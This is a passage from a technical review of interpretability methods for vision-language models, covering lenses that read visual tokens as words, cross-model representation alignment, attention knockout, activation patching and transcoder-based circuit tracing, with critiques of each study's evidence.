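The researchers sampled 100 image patches per model and used GPT-5 as a judge. For each patch, GPT-5 received the image, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five words a lens returned. It could accept a word as naming something visible in the box, as conceptually related to it, or as describing something elsewhere in the image. A visual token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 accepted at least one of the five words. GPT-5 saw only single words, even for LatentLens, partly because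 it found far-fetched connections when given whole captions.

Averaged over all 15 models and all layers studied, LatentLens made 68% of visual tokens interpretable, compared with 32% for the embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens. The older lenses also varied much more from model to model. The embedding lens made 34–62% of visual tokens interpretable in the OLMo models but fewer than 20% in the Qwen2 models. With LatentLens, the share of interpretable tokens stayed between 60% and 85% from the first layer to the last in almost all of the nine controlled models. With the logit lens, it stayed below 25% in the early layers of all nine, then reached 60–80% in the late layers of the OLMo ones. A researcher who had used only the logit lens could reasonably have concluded that visual tokens start out unreadable and become word-like near the output.

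Results for the six existing models were more mixed. LatentLens averaged 86% on Molmo-7B-D but only 33–35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the biggest drops to a few caption words whose vectors were the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. They corrected this by rescaling visual and text vectors separately so that each dimension had the same average and spread. The affected models then scored roughly 50–80% across all layers. The 68% average appears to predate this correction.

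DINOv2 was trained without text, but its visual tokens were about as interpretable as those of the other encoders. When connected to LLaMA3, 77.4% of them were interpretable, compared with 62.3% for SigLIP. However, interpretable visual tokens don't guarantee that a model describes images well. The DINOv2 models' captions scored 4.3–4.5 out of 10, while those of the CLIP and SigLIP models scored 6.6–7.1.

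The connector's training mattered more. In one of the CLIP models, Krojer and colleagues replaced captioning with a task that only required identifying whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image. The interpretable share fell from 72.3% to 38.1%, and none of the original top-five matches remained. Simplifying the connector to a single matrix changed the share by only 0.2 points. Captions seem to be needed somewhere in training for visual tokens to resemble words, but the encoder itself doesn't have to be trained on them.

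### The mid-layer leap

LatentLens can match a visual token from one layer with a word from another, so Krojer and colleagues checked which layers the closest words came from. In the model that combined OLMo with SigLIP, most of the closest matches for visual tokens at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest matches came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual token was in. They call this the mid-layer leap and also found it in the six existing models.

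A likely reason is that visual tokens already contain information about their context. The input vector for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, and the language model needs several layers to separate the two meanings. The image encoder has already put each visual token through a similar process, so the token resembles a partly processed word more than one the model has just looked up.

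Measurements of vector change support this explanation. By layer 4 of the frozen language models, the cosine similarity between a text token and its own input vector had often fallen below 0.4, while for visual tokens it often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. The leap also helps explain the embedding lens's weak results, since that lens compares visual tokens with words that have no context yet.

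The layer numbers are approximate because the researchers stored caption words at only eight layers, not including the input. Training the language model on images also changes the results. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers did this, visual tokens at the input matched words from layer 4, and their similarity to their input vectors eventually fell to 0.10.

### Where "dog" appears in GLM-5.2

In October 2026, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues applied lenses to a much larger model in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. They joined GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, to an existing image encoder through a connector of about 50 million parameters, and trained only the connector. They then asked whether the language model builds concepts such as "dog" from simpler visual features or receives them already formed from the connector.

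The logit lens seemed to support the first answer. The researchers compared the scores of "dog" and "grass" at every visual token in photographs of a dog on grass. In the early layers, "grass" scored higher almost everywhere, and "dog" began to score higher on the dog's patches only in the middle of the model's 78 layers. But with the Jacobian lens, the dog's patches read as "dog" from layer 12, and 70–90% of the grass patches read as "grass" at every depth.

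The researchers repeated the test with "dog" and "cat" on six photographs of each animal. They subtracted the rate at which "dog" outranked "cat" on cats, so that a general bias toward the word "dog" could not raise the result. The Jacobian lens separated dogs from cats starting at the first layer. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50, and it ranked "dog" above "cat" on the cats' patches until about layer 45.

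Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to a difference in coordinates. The logit lens assumes that every layer represents "dog" along the same direction as the last layer, but visual tokens enter GLM-5.2 in quite a different part of the space. At the input, the cosine similarity between the average visual token and the average text token was 0.02, so the two were almost at right angles. It rose to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by the last layer. Visual tokens at the input didn't resemble individual words either. Their best match in the word table averaged 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors. When an activation is this far from the output vectors, the lens's scores depend heavily on which words the model scores highly in general.

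The logit lens is also poorly suited to visual tokens in any image because it uses the output table, which predicts the next word, and the model never produces a word at an image position. Krojer and colleagues gave a model an image containing the printed word "couch". LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" or "potato", which would continue the word or phrase. The Jacobian lens is better suited to visual tokens because it counts their effects on later positions, including those where the model writes its answer.

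This may also be why the tuned lens, an attempt to repair the logit lens, has failed on images. It learns a correction for each layer so that the reading matches the model's final output at the same position. That may be a poor goal at positions whose output the model never uses. When Krojer and colleagues tried the tuned lens on four of their models, it raised the interpretable share by 1.8 points in one and lowered it in the other three.

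The Jacobian lens includes an average of what the remaining layers do, so it can recover information that those layers have yet to put into words. Its early readings suggest that the information is present and that later layers mostly translate it, not that the word "dog" has already formed by layer 12. A probe on the connector's output also supports this interpretation. It separated object patches from background patches with an AUC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen object patch scored higher than a randomly chosen background patch 96% of the time. The language model's 78 layers together improved the AUC by at most 0.03.

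However, that probe did not have to distinguish dogs from other animals. The evidence that the connector passes on an object's category, and not just its outline, comes mostly from the test on twelve photographs. Both lens tests also allowed only two words as labels, so a patch that resembled neither word still received one of them.

### Do separately trained models converge?

In one of Krojer and colleagues' experiments, a single matrix was, surprisingly, enough to connect two frozen models that had been trained separately. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, may explain why such a small connector works. It holds that as models grow, they converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. If the hypothesis is right, a connector mainly has to align the two models' representation spaces, which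 already have a similar layout.

A working connector is only weak evidence for this, because training might force a match between quite different spaces. A stricter test is to fit a simple map on some words and try it on others. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, November 2026) reports such a test using Jacobian-lens vectors from 45 models, so the test compared how activations affect the output as well as what they represent.

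The researchers first checked whether language models from different families arrange words the same way. For each model, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of 1,456 words. They then compared the models' tables of similarities using a measure that is 1 for proportional tables and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The agreement was 0.78 in late layers, 0.64 for the output vectors alone, without the Jacobian, and 0.002 after they shuffled the words.

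Next they looked for a rotation R that carries one model's word vectors x_w onto another's y_w. They chose R to minimise

Σ_w ‖R x_w − y_w‖²

while keeping all lengths and angles the same (the method also allows reflections). This is a strong restriction, because a general linear map could also stretch the space in some directions and squeeze it in others. Between language models, the researchers fitted R on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 new ones. They steered the receiving model with each rotated vector and measured how the scores of about 2,500 other words changed. In the middle layers, these changes had a correlation of 0.78 with those caused by the receiving model's own vector. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85, so the rotation achieved 92% of that.

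The researchers then rotated word vectors from language models into a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B. They subtracted the vector for "dog" from the vector for "elephant", rotated the result, and added it to the patch vectors at the end of the image encoder. They fitted the rotation without using the test words. In one experiment with an image of two dogs side by side, they changed the patch vectors for only one half. The model then named the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests. The rate was 100% with the model's own vectors and 0% with a rotation fitted on shuffled words. Three of the four language models that supplied the vectors had never received an image.

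Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, which might explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore also tested 19 image classifiers trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories. Rotated vectors from language models raised the odds of the intended category about twentyfold. Measured in log-odds, this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories. For these classifiers, "up to a rotation" is therefore only a rough description of the match.

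Part of the agreement comes from simple facts about which words are similar. GloVe vectors are an older kind of word vector built only from counts of which words occur near each other. After rotation, they still changed Qwen3-VL's answer about a whole image in 51% of tests, compared with 87% for Jacobian-lens vectors.

The agreement also disappeared for some encoders. DINOv2 matched language models in its activations but did no better than a random baseline on Jacobian-lens vectors. CLIP's image encoder no longer matched them once the researchers removed what its text network could explain. This evidence supports convergence among models that learn to output words or categories, a narrower claim than the hypothesis Huh and colleagues stated.

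### Reading the image encoder in words

The lenses discussed so far read activations inside the language model, after the connector. In November 2026, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the Jacobian lens back into the image encoder. For encoder layer ℓ, their lens is

J_ℓ = average over examples and patches of Σ_q ∂h_final,q / ∂h_ℓ,p

where p is a patch in the encoder and q runs over the text positions in the language model's last layer. Computing it means following the effect of a small change in the encoder through the connector and every layer of the language model. The finished matrix turns an encoder activation directly into a vector that the language model's output table can score.

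Used on its own, this lens returned words such as "photo" and "image" for almost every picture. Huang and Wang fixed this by subtracting μ, the average activation over a set of ordinary photographs. Apart from a rescaling step, the score becomes

s(w) = u_w · J_ℓ(h − μ)

which measures how this image differs from a typical one. This resembles Krojer and colleagues' correction for overly common neighbours, and the shared component of visual tokens seems to cause trouble for more than one kind of lens.

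Huang and Wang tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 128 photographs of 32 kinds of object, with no question attached. The object's name became easier to read towards the end of the encoder and stayed readable through the connector. It became harder to read at the start of the language model, then easier again in later layers. The information probably wasn't lost and then recovered, because there was no question from which the model could have recovered it. More likely, the early layers represent the object differently, or the lens fits those layers poorly. Not all of the nine models tested showed this pattern, and in DeepSeek-VL2 Small, object names were hard to read throughout.

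The lens can also label individual patches. In a photograph of a desk, it labelled a plant pot "cup" at encoder layer 18 and "plant" at layer 25. In a kitchen scene, "yellow" matched the banana and "blue" matched a bowl. These maps look more reliable than they are because the researchers chose the candidate words for each scene, and left a patch blank only if the best candidate ranked below 10,000th in the whole vocabulary.

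Averaging over many questions can blur an object's properties together. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a Jacobian for one question at a time, such as which word best describes an object's colour. It applies this Jacobian to the average of the object's visual tokens at the language model's input. For a picture of a yellow taxi, a colour question can give "yellow", whereas the embedding lens mostly returns the object's name. The method needs only a few images, but it works well on open questions only if the researchers limit it to words that the model is likely to answer with. Otherwise, the colour question can also return "taxi".

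The averaging may improve further. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some text positions have very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Its revised version groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and gives little weight to the groups that produce poor readings. The preliminary results cover only language models, so the revised version's value for visual tokens is unknown.

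### Could a richer lens find meaning that isn't there?

LatentLens compares each visual token with millions of vectors, all from descriptions of photographs, and has five chances to return a suitable word. Some of its matches could therefore be luck, for example a word like "background", which suits part of almost any picture.

Two experiments by Krojer and colleagues indicate how often this happens. After 100 of 12,000 training steps, when the connector had learned very little, the judge accepted only about 12% of visual tokens. This suggests that LatentLens doesn't make arbitrary vectors look meaningful. But in the model trained to answer "top" or "bottom", the judge accepted 38%, mostly because of a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". That is more than the embedding lens's average of 32% in the main comparison. Depending on the model, a substantial part of a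 LatentLens score could come from words that give little information about the patch.

The judge's definition of "interpretable" was also generous. Across ten of the models, only 65% of the accepted interpretations named something visible in the patch. Another 19% were conceptually related to the patch, with "foreground" the most common example, and 16% described something elsewhere in the image. A simple way to measure how often words match by chance would be to show the judge words that the lens had returned for a different photograph, but none of the controls described here does this.

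People checked the judge on 1,020 cases and agreed with it 84.4% of the time. Some agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The value was 0.68, which is good agreement for such a subjective task and implies a chance agreement of about 51%. However, the paper's own authors did the checking, with an average of 1.8 of them per case. Independent annotators would make the result more convincing.

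Neither check shows whether the model uses what the lens finds, and Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established this for LatentLens. They tried deleting either the interpretable or the uninterpretable visual tokens to see which mattered more for captions, but some models behaved strangely and they considered the results too preliminary to report. The 68% figure is therefore evidence that visual tokens can be named, but it doesn't show whether the names correspond to anything that affects the model's answer.

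De Senneville and colleagues' results for the embedding lens show that naming accuracy and steering success can differ widely. They tested how often each method picked the right word for a direction from four options, where chance is 25%. They then steered Qwen3-VL-4B along the same directions and measured how often its answer changed to the intended word.

| Property | Embedding lens: right word | Embedding lens: steering succeeded | Question-specific Jacobian: right word | Question-specific Jacobian: steering succeeded |
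|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 51.7% | 6.8% | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| Material | 64.5% | 15.0% | 78.9% | 82.2% |
| Object name | 61.4% | 4.7% | 78.7% | 43.8% |

The embedding lens picked the right object name well above chance, but its directions gave almost no control over the model's answer. The Jacobian method did much better on both tests.

Lee and colleagues found a similar advantage in GLM-5.2. They added the Jacobian-lens direction for "cat" to the visual tokens covering a dog. Across 12 images and two layers, the score for "cat" overtook the score for "dog" in at least 22 of 24 cases. Random directions and the logit lens's vector for "cat" each changed the answer in at most one case. Adding the "cat" direction to the text of the question changed no answers, so the effect depended on the image positions. The model still reported the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases.

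The same procedure failed on three Qwen3 models that Lee and colleagues had connected to the same encoder. It changed at most one answer in 12, even though the models described the unchanged images correctly. The Jacobian lens was also poor at distinguishing dogs from cats in these models. The reason is unclear because the models were smaller than GLM-5.2, came from a different family and were trained differently.

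Successful steering is also partly built into the method. A Jacobian-lens vector is the direction that should raise a word's score fastest, so adding it should produce that word at least sometimes. Effects the vector wasn't designed to produce are more informative. When Murphy and Brostow steered Qwen3-VL towards a new object and asked about its attributes without naming it, the answers matched the new object 74% of the time, compared with 6% without steering. Steering from one object to another worked much less well on a blank grey image, succeeding in 26% of tests. The vectors' effect therefore depends on what is in the picture, and they don't simply force the model to say a word.

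Huang and Wang tested whether a concept affects later reasoning. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a Canadian flag and asked for the country's capital. They then replaced the part of the activations associated with Canada with the corresponding part from a run on an Australian flag. The answer changed from "Ottawa" to "Canberra", even though the researchers had excluded words for capital cities from the directions they replaced. The swap worked reliably only when it used several directions per country. Swapping only the directions for the two country names left the answer as "Ottawa", which suggests that a concept in an image is spread over more directions than its name.

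A further test on flags checked whether the model needs these directions. Copying the country's component into a run on a grey image restored the correct capital in about 85% of cases. But in just 15% of cases, copying the component restored the answer and removing it from the normal run also made the answer wrong. The model seems to have other ways to reach the same answer. These experiments changed activations in the language model, so they don't test the encoder lens directly. Murphy and Brostow's steering at the end of the encoder comes closer to a direct test, but covers only that point.

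Even a lens with good steering directions captures only part of the computation. De Senneville and colleagues compared their question-specific readings with the model's own answers. The top word matched the model's answer about a third of the time, and the answer was among the top five words 52–65% of the time. Some mismatches were close, such as "vehicle" for "car".

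## Tracing the path from image to answer

When Huang and Wang swapped the Canadian flag's component for the Australian one, the model named a different capital, so the component affected the answer. Researchers can also use experiments like this to trace the route information takes from the visual tokens to the position where the model produces its answer. They block a link or replace an activation, then compare the new answer with the original.

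### Blocking attention links

Attention is the only step in the language model that moves information between positions, so blocking an attention link closes one possible route. Attention knockout does this by adding entries to the mask. For position t attending to position s, the mask becomes

M(t, s) = −∞ if s > t, or if s is in S and t is in T; otherwise 0

where S is the set of source positions, such as all the visual tokens, and T is the set of positions to cut off from them, such as the question. The first condition is the ordinary causal mask.

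As with the causal mask, the blocked links get a weight of zero, and softmax rescales the others so that they add up to one. Suppose a question word gives a weight of 0.5 to the image, 0.3 to earlier question words and 0.2 to itself. After knockout, the last two weights become 0.6 and 0.4. The intervention therefore removes the image's contribution and enlarges the others.

Researchers usually measure the effect as the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer:

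change = (p₂ − p₁) / p₁ × 100%

If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.48, the relative change is −0.32 / 0.80, or a 40% drop. A fall from 0.10 to 0.06 is also a 40% drop, so this measure can make a small absolute change look large.

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) applied knockout to four LLaVA models, using six types of question that the models answered correctly. They blocked links in nine neighbouring layers at a time and moved this window through the network. Kim and colleagues, who used the same formula on video, found that information can bypass a window that is too narrow.

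Blocking the question from attending to the image in about the first five of LLaVA-1.5-13B's 40 layers lowered the answer's probability by an average of roughly 60%. Blocking it around layer 10 caused a separate drop, which averaged about 21% for four of the six question types and was smaller for the other two. The first drop came mainly from blocking patches that did not show the objects in the question, and the second from blocking patches that did. The model seems to add general information about the scene to the question first, and the relevant details later.

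Blocking the last position from attending to the question also lowered the answer's probability, mostly when the block was in the middle layers. The drop was as large as about 30% for one question type. Blocking the last position from attending to the image had little effect. Zhang and colleagues concluded that visual information goes first to the question and then to the last position.

*What's in the Image?* (2024) supports the first step. The model still reached an F1 score of 0.4 (F1 combines precision and recall) when only the generated words were blocked from attending to the image, but it failed completely when the question's words were blocked instead.

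A large drop shows that the model can't easily do without a link, but a small drop may mean that the model switched to another route.

### Copying activations between runs

Without blocking any path through the model, activation patching tests whether an activation can affect the answer. It needs two inputs that lead to different answers, such as the same question asked about a photograph of a puppy and one of a goat. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher runs the model on the "clean" input, here the puppy, and stores an activation. The researcher then runs the model on the "corrupted" input, the goat, and replaces the activation at the same place with the stored one. If the answer moves towards "puppy", the stored activation carries information that can affect the answer.

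Let Δ be the logit of "puppy" minus the logit of "goat". A common measure of the effect is

restoration = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

If Δ is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the restoration is 3 / 5, or 0.6. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean run's preference, and 0 means it had no effect.

A researcher can easily corrupt a text input by replacing only the word "puppy" with another word that has the same number of tokens. In a photograph, however, no single visual token represents the puppy. Covering its patches or adding random noise produces an image unlike anything in training, so the model's activations may change because the image is strange rather than because the puppy is missing.

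*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with pairs of natural photographs whose labels differ in one element, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The researchers turned the labels into two-option questions. To corrupt the text instead of the image, they kept the image and replaced both options with wrong ones of the same length.

Golovanevsky and colleagues compared the image pairs with random noise in LLaVA-1.5-7B and BLIP, an older model that uses cross-attention. With noise, patching the small per-position networks in each layer (MLPs) had an effect only in the last layers. With image pairs, earlier and middle layers mattered too, and pairs made with an image generator gave similar results. This agrees with research on text models, which the researchers cite as support for their method, but the agreement doesn't prove that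 the results are right. The photographs in a pair can also differ in their backgrounds, though the researchers argue that this matters little because image encoders are robust to such differences.

### Two routes to the last position

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) used patching to revisit the route that Zhang and colleagues had described. A knockout study by Neo and colleagues had found that information went straight from the image to the last position when a model named an object. Salazar and colleagues suspected that both routes exist.

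Researchers ran Qwen3-VL-4B on pairs of images with the same question. During the run on the first image, they replaced the activations at the text positions, in every layer, with those from the run on the second. The text positions then carried information about the second image while the visual tokens carried information about the first, so the answer showed which of them the model relied on.

| Task | Answers that followed the text positions, simple shapes | Answers that followed the text positions, photographs |
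|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Position of an object in the image | 0% | 89.9% |

When the model named an object, information moved directly from the visual tokens to the last position. For spatial relations, the information first moved to the text positions in intermediate layers, after which patching the visual tokens no longer affected the answer. When the model located an object, the path depended on the images. The researchers suggest this is because photographs often contain other objects, so the model may have to find the right one first.

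The model also relied more on the text positions, even to name an object, when the prompt listed the possible answers. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types listed such options, which may be one reason they found so little direct flow.

Salazar and colleagues then blocked the direct route in tasks that normally used it. The model switched to the text positions and still performed the task. A knockout experiment can therefore reveal a route that the model wouldn't otherwise use. They found the same main patterns in LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5 and larger Qwen3-VL models.

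### Which attention heads carry the image

Each attention layer contains several heads. Each head computes its own queries, keys and values, and the layer adds their results together. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that carry visual information when a model names the main object in a photograph. Switching off one head at a time revealed little, because in 80% of cases no head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's logit.

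They therefore switched off many different groups of heads and fitted a linear model to the results:

predicted logit = b + Σ_h θ_h x_h

where x_h is 1 if head h is on and 0 if it is off, and θ_h estimates the head's contribution. In all ten models they tested, the formula explained more than 77% of the variation in the logit on average. The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers.

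A head's contribution did not correlate significantly with how strongly it attended to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little. Attention maps are a popular way to explain these models, but this result is a good reason not to use them to judge how much a head contributes. The maps were a better guide to which visual tokens mattered, with a correlation of 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

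The models also had spare capacity. Preserving most of the answer's logit took far fewer heads than removing it, and the gap grew with model size. This helps explain why switching off single heads had so little effect.

The image information went mainly to the word "ASSISTANT", which marks the start of the model's turn, and to the colon after it. The words of the question received almost none. Keeping only the links to these two positions preserved 97.7% of the logit that the most important heads produced. This fits the direct route that Salazar and colleagues found for naming objects, although the information arrives at a few positions near the end, not only the last one. A study that counts the marker as part of the question might not call this route direct.

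### When the picture contradicts expectation

Researchers have also tested what happens when a picture conflicts with what a model learned from text, as in the earlier blue banana example. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) ran ten models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 493 pictures of objects in unnatural colours. They use the term "arbitration" for the process that settles the conflict.

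They applied the logit lens to the last position at every layer and compared the scores for the visible colour and the expected one. On average, the visible colour took a lasting lead 36% to 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. An early lead didn't guarantee a correct answer. The crossover came at similar depths in LLaVA-OneVision (60%) and InternVL2-8B (66%), but the visible colour won in 96% of cases in LLaVA-OneVision and only 58% in InternVL2-8B.

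The information seemed to be present even when the model answered wrongly. Before the crossover, activations for a blue banana and a yellow banana differed by about as much in failures as in successes, so the researchers attribute the failures to arbitration rather than perception. They also report that the gap between the two scores in the final layer predicted a model's success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.847 across seven models. Some correlation is expected, because the final scores determine the answer.

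To test for causation, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched activations from a run on the normally coloured object into a run on the recoloured one. They replaced the activations at every position in a layer chosen from the crossover analysis, which changed 60–84% of answers from the visible colour to the expected one. They take this as evidence that the layer is causally involved in the decision. But the question was the same in both runs, and later layers receive only what the patched layer passes on. The rest of the patched run should therefore match the run on the normally coloured object whichever layer is patched, so the result can't show that the crossover layer is special.

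The partial patches are more useful. Replacing only the visual tokens changed 51–84% of answers, while replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2%. Patching only the last position changed 0–1%, probably because later layers could still read the original colour from the visual tokens. Reading the colour this way resembles the direct route for naming objects.

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite mistake. They showed five models a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. Accuracy was 86–96% when the pictures were ordinary or the question was about the colour shown. When the pictures were recoloured and the question was about the usual colour, accuracy fell to 17.7–55.7%, because the models often gave the colour shown in the picture.

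The researchers used only pictures for which a model had correctly answered both questions, one about the usual colour and one about the visible colour. They patched activations between the two questions while keeping the image the same. Only 2.5–4.8% of attention heads, mostly in the second half of the network, strongly affected which colour the model gave. When the researchers zeroed the outputs of the heads that promoted the change in answer, 68–96% of answers about the usual colour changed to the visible one, but only 0.8–7.5% of answers about the visible colour changed.

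Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models answer from the image by default and need a small set of heads to override that default. Some of these heads shift the balance between sources of information, and others write the answer. However, the sample was selective. LLaVA-NeXT answered only 21.7% of the conflict questions correctly, so its result describes at most about 102 of the 469 pictures. Kim, Kang and colleagues warn that setting a head's output to zero can push activations outside their normal range, so they used average values instead.

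The two studies are compatible. Lietzow and colleagues describe the case they studied as the more common one, and in both studies models usually gave the visible colour when asked for it. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) adds that seven of eight architectures have heads that write the answer that matches the image. Those heads lie at a similar depth when there is no conflict, so they may be part of how models answer visual questions in general.

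Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried to correct the mistakes by steering three models towards the visible colour. The largest gain in accuracy was 3.8 points, from steering InternVL2 at layer 3. Steering at layer 26, near the crossover, raised accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The outcome becomes visible at the crossover, but it can't necessarily be changed there.

### From features to circuits

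Patching can show that a layer or head is important without revealing what information it handles. Circuit tracing tries to describe the computation as a network of features that affect one another. It uses a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but takes the input to a layer's MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_in x + b_in))

TC(x) = W_out z + b_out

Here x is the MLP's input, z holds the feature strengths, and the W's and b's are learned. Researchers replace the MLP in every layer with a transcoder and leave the attention layers unchanged. They represent the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, MLP(x) − TC(x), as a separate "error node".

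The next step is an attribution graph for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features at each layer and position, the error nodes and the likeliest output words. Researchers hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values for that prompt and keep the same features active. This makes the remaining computation linear, so contributions simply add up. The edge from source s to target t is

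A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s → t) is the rate at which the target's input changes with it. For two features,

w(s → t) = g_tᵀ J d_s

where d_s is the direction the source feature adds to the activation, J describes how the frozen layers in between transform it, and g_t is the direction to which the target responds.

Suppose a feature for reddish spheres has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a Mars feature, so it contributes 2. A feature for blue oceans with an activation of 1 and a weight of −0.6 contributes −0.6, and an error node contributes 0.3. If nothing else feeds into the Mars feature, its total input is 2 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.7.

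In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model with about four billion parameters and 34 layers. They considered up to 7,500 features per prompt, ranked by influence on the output. They then kept the most influential nodes that together accounted for 80% of the total influence, and the most influential edges that accounted for 98%. This usually left fewer than 2,000 features, and people then simplified the graph further by hand.

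The researchers interpreted each feature by looking at the inputs that activated it most, then merged features that seemed to have the same function. The edge between two merged groups is the sum of the edges between their members. For features at image positions, they also used maps of where the image encoder attended, though they acknowledge these maps sometimes missed the relevant region.

To understand a graph for a picture of a sea otter, researchers examined the graph's features on 30 more pictures of sea otters. This made the features easier to interpret, but it could also have misled the researchers, because a feature for wet brown fur might look like a sea-otter feature in a set that contains only sea otters.

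### Circuits in Gemma 3

In one test, Yang and colleagues gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". They suppressed the features for the appearance of Mars in the middle layers and activated the features for Earth found in a second graph. Later features and the final answer changed to Earth. The Mars graph also contained space-shuttle features, although the picture showed no spacecraft. Features that combined an object's appearance with its meaning appeared mainly from about layer 20 onward.

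In another example, the model counted five fingers on a hand with six. Yang and colleagues' graph showed a path from the image through a feature for hands and the number five to the output "5". They found no feature for six objects, and "6" scored no higher than unrelated digits. They suggest the encoder may represent the sixth finger too weakly, or the language model may not use that information. The graph doesn't show which explanation is right, because evidence of a sixth finger could be in an error node or in a part the researchers pruned.

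The Mars test is good evidence that the chosen features can change the answer. But the researchers judged their interventions by inspecting examples and don't give a success rate. They acknowledge that the amount of human work makes quantitative evaluation difficult. They also ran the interventions on the version of Gemma that contained the transcoders, so the tests don't directly establish that the original model works the same way.

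### Visual grounding and hallucination

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) tried to test such graphs more systematically on the same model. Their transcoders had 40,960 features per layer, with 64 active at a time. On average, the transcoders left 4.9% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, almost the same as the 4.8% for comparable sparse autoencoders.

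The researchers used both methods to find the ten image patches that contributed most to a word in a caption, then removed them. In their examples, removing the transcoder's patches lowered the word's probability more. As a control, they paired photographs with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?". Removing the highlighted patches made almost no difference, but this would probably be true of any patches, since the question doesn't require the image. A more informative result is that the graphs for these questions contained few connections from the image to the answer.

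They also tested whether a graph's shape could reveal a hallucination, meaning an answer the image doesn't support. They collected 150 answers from the model, of which GPT-5 labelled 100 as hallucinated and 50 as correct. A simple classifier used five properties of each graph, including how far information travelled between positions and how evenly the activity was spread across features. It reached an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for random guessing in their setup.

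On average, information travelled 69.6 positions in correct answers and 64.5 in hallucinated ones, a small difference that could partly reflect the length of the text. Damianos and colleagues call the result preliminary and don't claim that it competes with detectors that examine the output.

Their features were also hard to tie to single meanings. Only 4 of the 40,960 were active for just one word, while about half were active for 21 to 100 words. Counting words is a strict test, because a feature that clearly represents dogs should be active for "dog", "puppy" and "terrier". Still, 45 features were active for every word in the sample, and these are unlikely to represent anything specific. The researchers reply that circuits are worth studying even when their features have several meanings. They advise treating the graphs as approximations and warn against using them alone to certify that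 a model is safe.

### What attribution graphs leave out

With its error nodes included, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the traced prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the match is exact because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders miss, so it doesn't show that the features explain the computation. The review describes earlier circuits, built with sparse autoencoders, whose interpreted parts had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 would mean fully reproducing the model's behaviour. Removing the error nodes severely disrupted that model.

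The errors also differ from one input to the next. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the replacement model matches the original only on the input it was built for. A graph for one picture of Mars may not apply to another picture, or even to the same picture with a different question. This is a practical concern because Salazar and colleagues found that the route changed when the prompt listed possible answers.

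Both transcoder studies used one four-billion-parameter model, and neither shows that larger models have similar circuits. Yang and colleagues add that separate transcoders for each layer can't properly represent a feature that spans several layers. They often found near-duplicates of visual features, and suggest that transcoders covering several layers might help. Computing time is also an obstacle. Building a graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on one high-end processor, but finding what activated its roughly 1,000 features took about 20 hours of processor time.

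Freezing attention leaves out how heads select patches, which is especially important for images. A graph can show that a head brought information from the patch with the dog, but not why it attended to that patch rather than the lawn. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) investigates this in Qwen3-VL-8B by patching a head's queries, keys and values separately. The query affects what the head looks for, the keys affect where it finds a match, and the values affect what it brings back. In one task, the model has to find the panel that contains a requested shape and then read the answer from it. The researchers chose pairs of images and questions so that copying the panel's location would lead to a different answer from copying its contents.

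## Finding features in video that persist over time

A cup may stay on a table for hundreds of frames of a video, and a feature for the cup should make it possible to follow it from one frame to the next. Features from a standard sparse autoencoder often fail to do this because they can switch off while the cup is still in view.

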